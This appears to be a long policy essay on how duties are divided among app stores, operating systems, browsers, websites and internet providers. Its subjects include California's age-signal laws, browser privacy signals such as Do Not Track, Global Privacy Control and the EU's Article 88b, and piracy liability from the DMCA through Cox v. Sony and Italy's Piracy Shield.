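California did not adopt Google's limit on who receives the signal. Ghanem had complained that under Utah's law a weather app would learn that its user was a child, and California's law has the same effect. But California's law bars developers from asking for more information than they need to comply and from sharing the signal for other purposes.

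### Whether a parent must consent

Published accounts disagree about whether California requires a parent's consent to download an app. Jones (2025) wrote in *App Stores, Device Makers Thrust Into Age Verification Battle* that stores would need a parent's permission for children under 16. *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026*, a guide for developers from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, also groups California with the states that require consent. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* reported that the law does not require consent.

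MediaPost is correct that the signed text does not require a store or developer to get a parent's consent before a download, and the 2026 amendments did not add such a duty.

The confusion probably comes from earlier drafts. In April 2025 the bill required stores to get consent for under-16s (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Age verification signals*, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 12–0 on 15 July after agreeing to remove that requirement (Bloomberg Government, *California Lawmakers Advance Age-Check Bill for App Stores*, 2025).

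California's privacy law, which predates AB 1043, still bars a business from selling or sharing the personal data of a child under 13 unless a parent agrees. Children aged 13 to 15 must agree for themselves. Both rules apply only if the business has actual knowledge of the child's age.

### How the signal ends the claim not to know

Before the operating system sent an age signal, a girl under 16 could tell Instagram that she was born in 1998. Meta could then say it believed she was an adult, and the privacy rule for under-16s would not apply, so the company gained nothing by checking her age further.

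From 2027, the law requires Meta to request the signal that carries the mother's answer, and Meta can't ignore the signal and then claim not to know what she answered. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), one benefit of the bill is that it could remove the industry's argument that companies have no definitive way of knowing users' ages.

Apple has to ask one question and pass on the answer. If it makes a good-faith effort to comply, it isn't liable for a wrong signal or for what Meta does with a correct one. Most of the work of protecting the child therefore returns to the app maker, as Apple advocated in its white paper.

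Meta also benefits, because the signal lets it identify adults without collecting identity documents. Another California law bars social media companies from giving a user an "addictive feed" unless they know that the user is not a minor or have a parent's consent. Meta's business depends on such feeds, so the signal is valuable to it.

But the signal may be false, for example if the girl sets up the phone herself and says she is 18. Meta then receives an adult signal and must treat it as the main evidence of her age unless its own records contain "clear and convincing" information to the contrary. A suspicion based on her posts about homework may not be enough. Since the 2026 amendments, a developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply also isn't liable for an erroneous signal. A false signal therefore gives Meta a better excuse than it had before the law, although an accurate one from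 a parent leaves it with none.

The Age Verification Providers Association objected that the bill "does not require any degree of age assurance," according to Privacy Daily's *Age Verification Providers Criticize Calif. Bill on Age Assurance Signals* (2025). The association has a commercial interest because its members sell age checks, but the international standard on age assurance also treats an unchecked declaration as a weak control. Virginia's *Bill Study* notes that the app store laws in the stricter states also let a parent declare a child's age, so the gap between those laws and the bill is smaller than it looks.

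A parent setting up a phone for an eight-year-old has less reason to lie about the child's age than the child does, so the signal should be more reliable than a date of birth that each app collects from the child. It will be least reliable for teenagers who set up their own phones or are given one still registered with a parent's age. The law also exempts companies from liability when someone other than the main user is using a shared device.

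Using a browser is a less effective way around the age signal than it is in Texas. Once Instagram's app has received the girl's signal, the law treats Meta as knowing her age when she uses the same account on its website. But if she signs up through Safari and never installs the app, the law doesn't require a signal.

### Who wanted the law

Google still opposed the bill on 15 July 2025, the day of the Senate committee's vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Opposes California App-store Age-check* (2025). By 9 September it was calling the bill "one of the most thoughtful approaches we’ve seen thus far," as quoted in *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (2025), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. In the same release, Meta applauded Wicks for centralising "age verification" in app stores and operating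 systems, although the bill relies on someone typing in an age, without verification.

Before Google changed its position, the Senate dropped requirements that stores obtain parental consent and that developers give parents tools to limit a child's time in an app or manage the content the child saw. The timing suggests these changes helped win Google over, though Google did not say so. Meta had campaigned for parental consent in other states but was still willing to support a bill without it.

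A change of definition helped device makers. The early bill placed duties on any "covered manufacturer", which included companies that make devices but not the software that runs them. The September amendments moved those duties to the operating system provider. For a Lenovo laptop running Windows, that should mean Microsoft. Three days later, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Age verification signals* (2025) still listed Lenovo as an opponent, along with the industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The listed supporters included Pinterest, Common Sense Media and Children Now, a child advocacy group that sponsored the bill. Apple, Google and Meta were on neither list.

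NetChoice, which represents both Google and Meta, asked Newsom to veto the bill less than three weeks after the two companies praised it. In *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, Lilly (2025) argued that app stores would still have to collect and keep detailed age data that criminals could steal. But the law requires no identity documents, and a stolen birth date is much less harmful than a stolen passport. Lilly also argued that the bill violates the First Amendment because its purpose is to restrict lawful content. The bill's drafters had tried to avoid that objection by requiring only an age signal and not regulating how apps are designed.

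Film studios and streaming companies also lobbied against the bill, and Newsom raised some of their concerns when he signed it. In his signing message, printed in the California Legislature's *Assembly Journal* (2025), he asked legislators to address accounts that families share across several devices. A television streaming service may already know which profile belongs to a child, while the signal describes only the device's main user.

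### What changed in 2026

Wicks answered with a second bill, AB 1856, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, had asked that services with family accounts rely on their own records instead of the signal. It had also asked that developers be able to exempt themselves from the law by telling app stores to block minors from downloading their apps.

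The second request would have moved the work back to the store. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026), Wicks refused because any developer that found its legal duties towards children inconvenient could have shut children out. The studios did get a partial fix for family accounts. When a parent has told a streaming service that a profile belongs to a nine-year-old, that information now overrides the age signal.

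Wicks also tried to extend the system to browsers, which would have passed the signal to websites legally required to check ages. TechNet opposed an extension to online services, arguing that these services have no common way to implement it. EFF, the digital rights group, said the extension would add to the original law's harm to speech and privacy. The legislature dropped the plan before the final votes, so the system still does not cover children who never install the app.

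### Operating systems with no company behind them

AB 1043 originally defined an operating system provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the software. That definition fits Apple easily but not Linux, a family of free operating systems. Thousands of people and companies write parts of Linux, and groups such as the volunteer-run Debian project assemble those parts into complete systems that anyone may copy and change.

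Under that definition, a volunteer who improves Debian's installer "develops" an operating system, and arguably so does a teacher who adapts a copy for a school's old laptops. Neither has a legal department or controls the copies other people use. If Debian added an age question, anyone could lawfully publish a version without it, so the state could threaten volunteers with penalties of thousands of dollars per child and still not get a reliable age signal.

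After Linux developers and EFF objected, a May 2026 amendment added an exemption. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. The law also no longer applies to operating systems with no account setup on the device.

The exemption depends on a system's licence, although the original problem was that some systems had no company responsible for them. Canonical, the company behind the Linux system Ubuntu, could probably build an age screen easily, but the exemption appears to cover it too. Google publishes the core of Android under an open licence, but most Android phones also contain Google's closed software, so a court would probably not let Google use the exemption for them. Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age verification law* (2026)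 identifies SteamOS as a harder case. This Linux-based system for gaming devices comes with a closed app store owned by the games company Valve. Valve is easy to identify and fine, and its store may have duties under the law even if its operating system does not.

Colorado's SB26-051, a 2026 bill, follows California's basic design of a declared age at setup, a signal to apps, and enforcement by the attorney general. It also exempts open-source systems, and the case for the exemption is the same as in California. When nobody controls an operating system, placing a duty on it can punish contributors without making children safer.

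### Draft bills that would bar private suits

In autumn 2026, POLITICO investigated draft bills from Apple and Google that would bar private suits. *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills* (McConvey, 2026) covered the companies' campaign that October. California's law already bars such suits, unlike the laws in Texas and Utah.

The penalties can be large even with a ban on private suits. If a company's negligent violation affected 10,000 children, California could seek up to $25 million, or $75 million if the violation was intentional. But only the attorney general can bring the case, and families could not sue if the office chose not to. The legislature's analysts expected enforcement to cost the state at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if the attorney general hired staff for it, and probably nothing if the attorney general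 did not pursue it.

Apple and Google have a reasonable argument that companies will sometimes make honest mistakes when checking ages, and that thousands of separate lawsuits could do more harm than those mistakes. Lawmakers could protect companies that act in good faith, as California does, and still let families sue those that don't.

### Pornhub's case for checking the device

Aylo, which owns Pornhub, wants governments to move age checks from websites to devices. By 2025, nearly half of American states had passed laws requiring pornographic sites to verify visitors' ages. In November 2025, *WIRED* reported that Aylo had written to Apple, Google and Microsoft, urging them to check ages on the device and pass the result to websites.

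Aylo's main evidence comes from Louisiana, where Pornhub began checking ages in 2023. The company says its traffic there fell by about 80% and argues that visitors went to sites that ignore the law. The shift in searches described earlier, from sites that complied to sites that did not, partly supports this argument. But the fall in traffic doesn't show how many of the lost visitors were children, whom the law was meant to keep out, or how many were adults who disguised their location or stopped watching.

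Moving the check to the device would solve only some of this. Adults could prove their age once, without showing documents to a pornographic site, so they would have less reason to seek out a site that doesn't check. But a site that already ignores the law could ignore an age signal too. A filter on the device can block such a site without its cooperation, but only if someone turns the filter on. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, has recommended such filters and says that a VPN can't defeat them.

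Apple's white paper in effect replies to Aylo by arguing that the sites that host adult content should check the age of the people who want it. ACT went further and ran advertisements alleging that "major porn sites" were behind the app store bills. The Free Speech Coalition told Pluribus News that it had no part in those bills, and pointed out that app stores largely ban adult content anyway. Dawn Hawkins of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, accused ACT of confusing legislators by mixing up two proposals.

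California nearly gave the adult industry part of what it wanted. Free Speech Coalition's *California AB 1043* notes that lawmakers removed a provision of the bill that would have made the age signal available to websites. AB 1856 would have restored that access through the browser, but lawmakers took that provision out too. When the law takes effect in January, it will require iPhones to send apps, including weather apps, a signal that a user is between 13 and 15, for example. It won't require them to send the signal to websites such as Pornhub, which has no app in Apple's store.

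## Privacy choices: websites, browsers and operating systems

Do Not Track, a privacy signal that browsers began sending more than a decade before California's age signal, was the first serious attempt to let people refuse online tracking once, in their browser, instead of on every website. Nobody was required to act on it, whereas apps that receive California's age signal will be. Firms still disagree about which layer should record a user's refusal to be tracked and which should have to obey it.

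### A request that websites could ignore

Suppose a man in Sacramento opens an article about back pain on a newspaper's website. The page contains instructions to fetch advertisements and invisible measuring scripts, so his browser sends requests to perhaps thirty other companies he has never heard of. Many of them have already stored a cookie, a small file with an identifying number, in his browser. The browser sends each company's number back with the request and usually reveals which site he is on. A company with code on thousands of websites can therefore link the back pain article to the shoes he looked at last week.

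Do Not Track was a browser setting that added the line "DNT: 1" to each request the browser sent. Researchers built a prototype in 2009, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed the general idea in 2010, and all the major browsers offered the setting by the end of 2012. The line only asked companies not to track the user. An advertising company still received the user's cookie and decided for itself how to respond to the request.

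No American law required companies to obey a browser signal asking them not to track a user. Advertising groups promised in February 2012 to honour such a signal, but they never agreed with privacy advocates on what "tracking" meant. The advertisers were willing to stop choosing ads by a person's browsing history, but wanted to keep collecting much of the data for other purposes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, spent years trying to settle on a definition.

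Microsoft then turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10. The advertising industry objected that the signal now reflected Microsoft's wishes rather than the user's, and told its members they could ignore it. The objection had some merit, although a default that permits tracking is equally weak evidence of what the user wants.

The main advertising alliance left the W3C talks on Do Not Track in 2013. California passed a law that year requiring websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, and a site could comply by saying that it ignored it. W3C closed its working group in January 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards, partly because trackers could use the signal to tell one browser from another.

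### Who answers for a plug-in on a children's site

While the Do Not Track talks were failing, the FTC was dividing binding duties among mostly the same firms. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, requires websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data. By 2010 many of these sites contained plug-ins, such as an advertising network's code or Facebook's "Like" button, which collected data directly from the child's browser. The site could say it had collected nothing, and the plug-in's maker could say it didn't know the plug-in was on a children's site.

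In August 2012 the FTC proposed to make both the site and the plug-in maker responsible. The plug-in maker would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was collecting data through a children's site. Facebook and other plug-in makers objected that "reason to know" could force them to monitor huge numbers of websites. Children's publishers and app developers said that they couldn't see or control what plug-ins collected, and that small developers would lose free tools and advertising income. App store operators wanted an assurance that the rule wouldn't cover them. Children's privacy advocates wanted both sites and plug-in makers to have duties.

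The FTC's revised children's privacy rule, which took effect in July 2013, makes a children's site responsible for the data its plug-ins collect, even if the site never receives that data. The FTC reasoned that the site chooses its plug-ins and is in the best position to deal with parents. A plug-in maker is liable only if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a children's site, for example because the site has told it so. App stores that only offer other companies' apps have no duties under the rule.

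The app stores got what they wanted and the plug-in makers got most of what they wanted, but the children's sites lost. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the rule because she thought the statute didn't let the FTC hold a site responsible for data it neither collected nor received.

The FTC's reasoning is sound but incomplete. A small games site can't inspect an advertising network's servers, but it can remove the network's code, and the threat of liability gives it a reason to ask questions before installing that code. The network is liable only if it has actual knowledge, so it is better off not asking. When Google and YouTube paid $170 million in 2019 to settle a COPPA case over children's channels, regulators could cite sales pitches in which YouTube had boasted to toy makers of its popularity with children. Regulators would find it much harder to prove actual knowledge against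 a plug-in maker that said less about its audience.

### Global Privacy Control

In 2020 a group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers launched Global Privacy Control. It works almost the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests, but it restricts websites less. A newspaper that receives the signal from a reader in California may still record what he reads on its own site, but it must not sell his data or share it with other companies for advertising.

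In 2018 California gave its residents the right to stop sales of their personal data, and the state's regulations later made the browser signal a valid way to use that right. Consumer Reports' *California Business Groups (Still) Want It To Be Hard To Use Your* explains that businesses covered by the state's privacy act must already respond to these signals. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the signals. An investigator can test compliance fairly easily by switching the signal on and watching where a website sends data.

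Websites now had to obey a signal that most browsers didn't send. MediaPost's *California Governor Vetoes Bill Mandating Browser-Based Opt-Out Signals* lists Mozilla, Brave and DuckDuckGo as developers that had built it in. But according to Consumer Reports' *California Business Groups Want It To Be Hard To Use Your Privacy*, users of Chrome and Microsoft's Edge in 2024 had to find and install an extension to send the signal, and people who used Safari or wanted a setting for their whole phone had no way to send it.

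### The veto of AB 3048

AB 3048, a 2024 California bill by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to offer the setting. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter asking him to veto it. The main advertisers' associations also signed the letter, as did TechNet and CCIA, the trade association that later sued over the app store laws.

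California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 3048 (Lowenthal) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) argues that a browser can pass on a user's choice but has almost no way to make a website respect it, so users would blame the browser for other firms' violations. This is true, and a good reason to put the duty to obey on the website. The letter also claims that state law lets websites ignore the browser's signal. If that were right, AB 3048 would have produced another Do Not Track, but the state privacy agency's regulations expressly reject this reading. Websites that honour the signal in a particular way may leave out certain opt-out links, but they can't post the links and ignore the signal.

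The letter also argued that companies offer operating systems worldwide and can't easily alter them for Californians alone. Apple has since shown with its age checks in Texas that it can change how iPhones work for a single state.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 20 September. In his *AB 3048 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that no major mobile operating system had an opt-out signal, and that to keep phones usable, design questions should be "first addressed by developers, rather than by regulators". He did not raise this concern about browsers, and said most of them either had the option or let users add it.

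The governor's reason was odd in two ways. The bill was meant to add the setting that phones lacked, and developers had shown little interest in adding it themselves. His objection also applied to only half the bill. A California governor can't veto part of an ordinary bill, but Lowenthal could meet the objection by reintroducing the other half.

### AB 566 and the narrower duty

Lowenthal's next bill, AB 566, still covered mobile operating systems at first. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version that would have given them until six months after the privacy agency wrote its regulations to comply. Lawmakers later removed operating systems from the bill. A later version applied to browser engines, the components that turn a page's code into what appears on the screen. Privacy Daily's *Browser engines carved out from California opt-out preference bill* (2025) reports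 that these were removed too. That change made sense, because an engine's developer may have no contact with the user, who changes settings in the browser.

The final Assembly vote was 57 to 3, and Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. From 1 January 2027, any browser that a business develops or maintains must include a setting that sends the signal. The setting must be "easy for a reasonable person to locate and configure", according to the statutory text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.136* (2025). Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.136* shows that a browser maker that complies isn't liable when a website breaks the law after receiving the signal, which leaves the duty to honour the signal with the website.

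Under AB 566, a man in Sacramento will be able to turn on a setting in Chrome that tells a newspaper to stop selling his data. If he reads the newspaper in its app instead, Chrome won't send that request, and the law doesn't require the phone's operating system to send it.

Newsom signed the age-signal law in the same month, although it dictates the design of operating systems at least as much as a privacy switch would have. He may have thought that protecting children justified more interference, or his view of such mandates may have changed within a year. His earlier objection to regulating operating systems had already led to their removal from the privacy law.

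California's law may also affect users in other states. Privacy Daily notes that about a dozen states require businesses to honour opt-out signals, but only California requires browsers to offer one. Google may find it simpler to add the setting to Chrome for everyone than only for Californians, and the signal would then have legal force in those other states. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) reports that some advocates want to extend the duty to smart devices next.

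### Google's part in the opposition

Google makes Chrome and sells advertising. Adding a switch to Chrome would cost it very little, but every person who used it would be worth less to Google's advertising business and to the websites that buy its services. Google never took a public position on AB 566.

Google privately organised opposition to the bill. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Google emailed small business owners, including one in Rhode Island, warning that the bill would hurt their ability to reach customers with online ads and asking them to sign a petition against it. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, the Google-funded group that had also sent voting advice to members of the European Parliament. A year earlier, Google had emailed businesses that had taken part in its training programme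 to ask for help against AB 3048.

Spending on the bill is harder to trace. Google reported spending nearly $700,000 on lobbying California's leaders in 2025, but that total covers several bills. It paid almost $100,000 to the Chamber of Commerce, which led the public opposition, and $2,500 to TechNet. It is unclear how much of either payment went towards this bill, and the Chamber wouldn't say. Google registered an interest in 17 bills but declared its position on only one, about age verification.

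This is strong evidence that Google tried to stop the bill, but weak evidence that it succeeded. The Markup credits the emails with blocking AB 3048, but in his veto message Newsom discussed operating systems and didn't mention small businesses. Lowenthal's office said it had received no signatures or messages from small businesses about AB 566, and Lowenthal learned of the email campaign from a reporter. However, before the final vote he delayed the law to 2027 and amended it to protect browser makers from liability. When reporters asked who had wanted these changes, he said only that he had listened to "colleagues and stakeholders".

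Some of the business owners had misunderstood the bill. At a press conference that the council arranged, the owner of an online baby shop worried that customers who opted out of her weekly emails would also miss her discounts. The signal concerns the sale and sharing of personal data and does not affect a shop's emails to its own customers. She and another owner were right to fear that they could no longer target ads at people who opted out. Small shops rely on such ads to find customers, and a legislator could reasonably weigh that loss against the customers' privacy.

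### Europe's first attempt

In the EU, a website needs consent before it stores or reads most cookies, so doing nothing counts as refusing. Websites therefore ask every visitor for consent, usually with a banner. A browser setting would spare people the banners, and websites would no longer control how the choice is presented.

In January 2017, as part of a new ePrivacy Regulation, the European Commission first proposed requiring browsers to offer an option to stop third parties from storing information on the user's device. Browsers would also have had to ask the user to choose a setting at installation. The European Parliament's position that October went further and would have blocked tracking by default and required websites to obey the browser's signal, a requirement that Do Not Track lacked.

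Advertisers said the rule would destroy the income that paid for free websites. News publishers added that it would put a few browser makers, including Google and Apple, between newspapers and their readers. The publishers' concern was reasonable, because a company that controls the browser controls how the privacy choice is presented and can favour its own advertising business. National governments dropped the browser article from their draft but could not reach a deal with Parliament on the rest. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the whole proposal.

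### Article 88b

The idea came back nine months later in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that accompanied changes to the EU's AI law. This time the Commission proposed duties for both websites and browser makers. Under the proposed Article 88b, websites would have to let people give or refuse consent through an automatic signal and respect their choice. Browser makers, except small and medium-sized firms, would have to provide the signal. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that websites would have 24 months to comply and browser makers 48 months. Media companies would not have to obey the signal.

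| Measure | Must browsers offer the signal? | Must websites obey it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | No | No | W3C closed its group in 2019 |
| Global Privacy Control in California | Not until 2027 | Yes | In force |
| AB 3048 | Yes, and mobile operating systems | Yes, under existing law | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AB 566 | Yes | Yes, under existing law | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU Article 88b | Yes, except smaller firms | Yes, except media companies | National governments deleted it; Parliament has yet to decide |

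Broadcasters and publishers called the exemption too limited to keep their industry viable, in a statement reprinted in Advanced Television's *Media raises concerns on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Publishers also told Digiday they doubted that it would work in practice, because newspapers sell much of their advertising space through other companies and the exemption would depend on what those companies did with the signal. Bert Verschelde of the Belgian publisher DPG Media feared that as many as 75% of European browsers would refuse all targeted ads. He expected large platforms whose users log in to benefit, since they don't need cookies to recognise people. *Digital Omnibus*, a position paper from the German media group Bertelsmann, warns of strengthening existing gatekeepers or creating new ones.

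The media companies also argued that one answer in a browser can't be the "specific" consent that EU law requires. This is a good argument against blanket consent but not against blanket refusal, because the law doesn't require a refusal to be specific.

Google paid for the most quoted estimate of what a browser-level privacy choice would cost. Implement Consulting Group, a Danish firm, calculated in March 2026 that such a choice would cut consent rates by at least 60 to 65%, so a website where 80% of visitors now consent would be left with about 30%. It estimated that European businesses would lose €40–50 billion a year in sales generated by advertising. The firm based its estimate partly on what happened when Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track people.

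noyb, an Austrian privacy group, calls Google's figures far-fetched because they assume a single switch that turns off tracking everywhere, whereas the Commission meant people to be able to make exceptions for particular websites. How much that would help a newspaper depends on how often readers would bother to make one. But the industry's forecast is awkward for the industry even if it is accurate. EU law requires consent to be freely given, and if well over half of it would vanish once people could refuse in one place, many of them probably never wanted to give it. noyb says that only 3–10% of people want tracking, while manipulative banners get up to 90% to accept.

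The EU's data protection authorities supported the automatic signal, and the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) asked governments to keep it, but the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, deleted it in June 2026. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note by the country then chairing the talks, attributes the deletion to thin evidence on the economic and human rights effects, the lack of an impact assessment, and technical difficulties. Without an impact assessment from the Commission, lobbyists could supply their own figures.

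Google lobbied for the deletion, as did European publishers and the French advertising industry. Campaigners and parts of the trade press blame Google, but Germany and France were among the governments that opposed the signal. German and French politicians have reasons to listen to their own countries' newspapers that don't apply to Google. The publishers and Google wanted the same result, even though the publishers mainly feared firms like Google.

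The Council settled its full position on 21 October. Websites would still ask for consent, but *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists six purposes that would not need it, including a website's own anonymous visitor counts and the measurement of ads based only on the page being viewed. Users would be able to refuse with one click, and the website would then have to wait four months before asking again. The Commission had wanted six months. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany thought three months were enough and voted against the whole package, along with Austria and Estonia.

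Someone who regularly visits 50 websites and refuses tracking on all of them could still face 150 banners a year under the Council's text. With a binding browser signal, she could refuse tracking once in her browser and make exceptions for any sites she chose.

Parliament could still restore the signal, as nineteen organisations asked in September (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied*). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that, and the governments that deleted Article 88b would still have to agree to restore it.

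## Online piracy: platforms, internet providers and domain-name services

Since the 1990s, film studios and record companies have pressed website hosts, internet providers, search engines, payment firms and domain-name services to help stop illegal copying. Each of these businesses has tried to keep its share of the work small. The pressure came from outside the technology industry, whereas in the disputes over age checks and privacy signals, technology firms mostly tried to place duties on each other. The piracy dispute is also older and has produced more lawsuits.

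### The bargain of 1998

Early court rulings showed that online services could be held liable for their users' copyright infringement. In 1993 a court held the operator of a computer bulletin board liable for Playboy photographs that a subscriber had uploaded, although the operator said he removed them as soon as he found out. Two years later another court let a claim go ahead against Netcom, which had only connected a bulletin board to the internet. The Clinton administration's 1995 policy paper, quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020), concluded that "the best policy is to hold the service provider liable", since providers would then have a reason to prevent infringement.

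A bill based on that paper stalled because the industries could not agree on it. Copyright owners, telephone companies and internet firms then negotiated a compromise, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The compromise created conditional safe harbours from damages and left the courts to decide who was liable outside them.

For a host such as YouTube, the main condition is a procedure called notice and takedown. The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, sets out what happens when someone uploads a pirated film:

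1. The studio sends the host a notice that identifies the film and where to find it.
2. The host promptly removes the film and tells the uploader.
3. If the uploader thinks this was a mistake, he can say so in a counter-notice, under penalty of perjury.
4. The host restores the film 10 to 14 business days later, unless the studio has sued him.

The host must also remove a pirated film that it learns about in some other way, but it does not have to go looking.

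An internet provider has nothing to take down, because a pirated film only passes through its cables. To qualify for protection, it must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances" and reasonably carry it out. The statute does not specify how many violations make someone a repeat infringer.

Dividing the work between studio and host was sensible, because a studio knows which films it owns and whom it has licensed, and a host can delete one file without affecting anything else. But the studio has to find the film again each time someone uploads a new copy. The Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew". Many online services, which did not do the searching, told the Office that the system was a success.

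### SOPA and PIPA

Notice and takedown doesn't work against a site whose operator lives abroad and ignores notices. In 2011 Congress considered two bills that would have required American firms to cut off such sites: the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate and the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House. Under SOPA, the attorney general could have obtained a court order against a foreign site and served it on firms at four layers of the stack.

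| Firm | What it would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Internet provider | Stop the site's domain name from leading to the site |
| Search engine | Stop linking to the site |
| Payment firm | Stop processing American customers' payments to it |
| Advertising network | Stop placing advertisements on it |

SOPA would have given internet providers five days to comply, according to the bill's text in Burr's *SOPA & ACTA overview*. The first draft also let a copyright owner demand, without first going to court, that payment and advertising firms drop a site.

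The film, music and video game industries' trade associations supported the bills. So did ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, whose *PIPA/SOPA* (2011) defended the bills against critics. Opponents included Google, Mozilla, Reddit and Wikipedia. Engineers warned that blocking domain names would undermine a security system that lets a computer check whether the answer to a domain-name lookup is genuine.

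Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Darrell Issa offered an alternative, the OPEN Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* (2012) explains that a federal trade agency would have investigated foreign sites and only payment and advertising firms would have had to act on its orders. Search engines and internet providers would have had no duties. Google supported this version, which would have spared its search engine but still placed duties on its advertising network, the largest at the time.

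On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia closed for the day and Google covered its logo with a black censor bar. Tens of thousands of sites joined the protest, according to R Street's *ISP site blocking is not the way to combat online piracy*. Congress shelved both bills within days. Unlike the school districts in the earlier example, internet companies could fight back cheaply, because they could reach millions of voters through their own home pages. The studios could not. The companies also had a cause that voters cared about, and few people would probably have called Congress just to spare Google the expense of removing links.

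### A billion dollars for not cutting people off

Record companies were meanwhile trying to get more out of the 1998 bargain. In 2013 and 2014 they sent Cox Communications, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite warnings. Over the two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, about one for every 5,000 notices, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

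In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Cox had not reasonably carried out its policy and had therefore lost its safe harbour. The ruling took away Cox's best defence, though it did not make the company liable. Sony and other music companies sued Cox that year. In 2019 a jury awarded them just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total.

The appeals court threw out the award in 2024. It found that Cox did not profit directly from piracy, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. It still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement, because Cox had kept serving people it knew were infringing.

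On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling too. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' illegal copying only if it intended its service to be used that way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. Either the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising its service as a way to get free music, or it offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and knowing that particular subscribers were infringing was not enough to make it liable.

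Thomas relied partly on a 1984 decision that protected Sony itself when film studios sued over its video recorders. Ochoa objects that Sony had no further contact with customers after selling them a recorder, whereas Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could stop serving them. This is a good point about what Cox knew, but Cox could act on that knowledge only by disconnecting whole households, including people who had never pirated a song.

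Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had made the 1998 safe harbour for internet providers obsolete. Providers cut off repeat infringers to gain protection from lawsuits, and they have little reason to do so if those lawsuits will fail anyway. The majority replied, correctly, that the safe harbours are a defence and do not create liability, but this does not answer Sotomayor's point about incentives. Hosts still have a stronger reason than internet providers to act, by removing files, because the Court kept a separate rule that makes a service liable if it profits directly from infringement it could stop.

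The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to protect AI companies as well when their users generate infringing copies.

### One address, many websites

When copyright owners can't remove a foreign site or sue its operator, they can ask for access to it to be blocked. People reach a website by its domain name, such as example.com, but computers find it by a numerical internet address. A service called a resolver looks up the address for each name. Most people use their internet provider's resolver, though Google and Cloudflare also run free public ones. A blocking order can require a resolver's operator not to give out the address for a name, or require an internet provider not to carry traffic to an address.

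Italy's Piracy Shield system began operating in early 2024. Rights holders, chiefly football broadcasters, enter the domain names and IP addresses of pirate streams into the system, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Serie A, the top football league, had the software built and gave it to the communications regulator, AGCOM. The league needs fast blocking because a match lasts only about two hours.

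On Saturday 24 February 2024, Piracy Shield blocked an IP address belonging to Cloudflare, whose delivery network sits between websites and their visitors to speed up pages and absorb attacks. Many Cloudflare customers share the same address, and Cloudflare uses the site name sent by a visitor's browser to return the right site. Because Italian internet providers had stopped all traffic to the address, lawful sites, including a charity's, were unreachable for hours along with the pirate stream.

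One address can serve thousands of sites. Firms deeper in the stack often cannot separate the pirate from its neighbours.

| Who acts | What it can cut off | What else is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Host | One file | Usually nothing |
| Resolver | One domain name | Every lawful page and file under that name |
| Internet provider, by address | One internet address | Every other site at that address |
| Internet provider, by account | One household | Its work, schooling and banking |

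Blocking by domain name can also cut off lawful content. In October 2024, Piracy Shield blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and people in Italy lost access to their own files.

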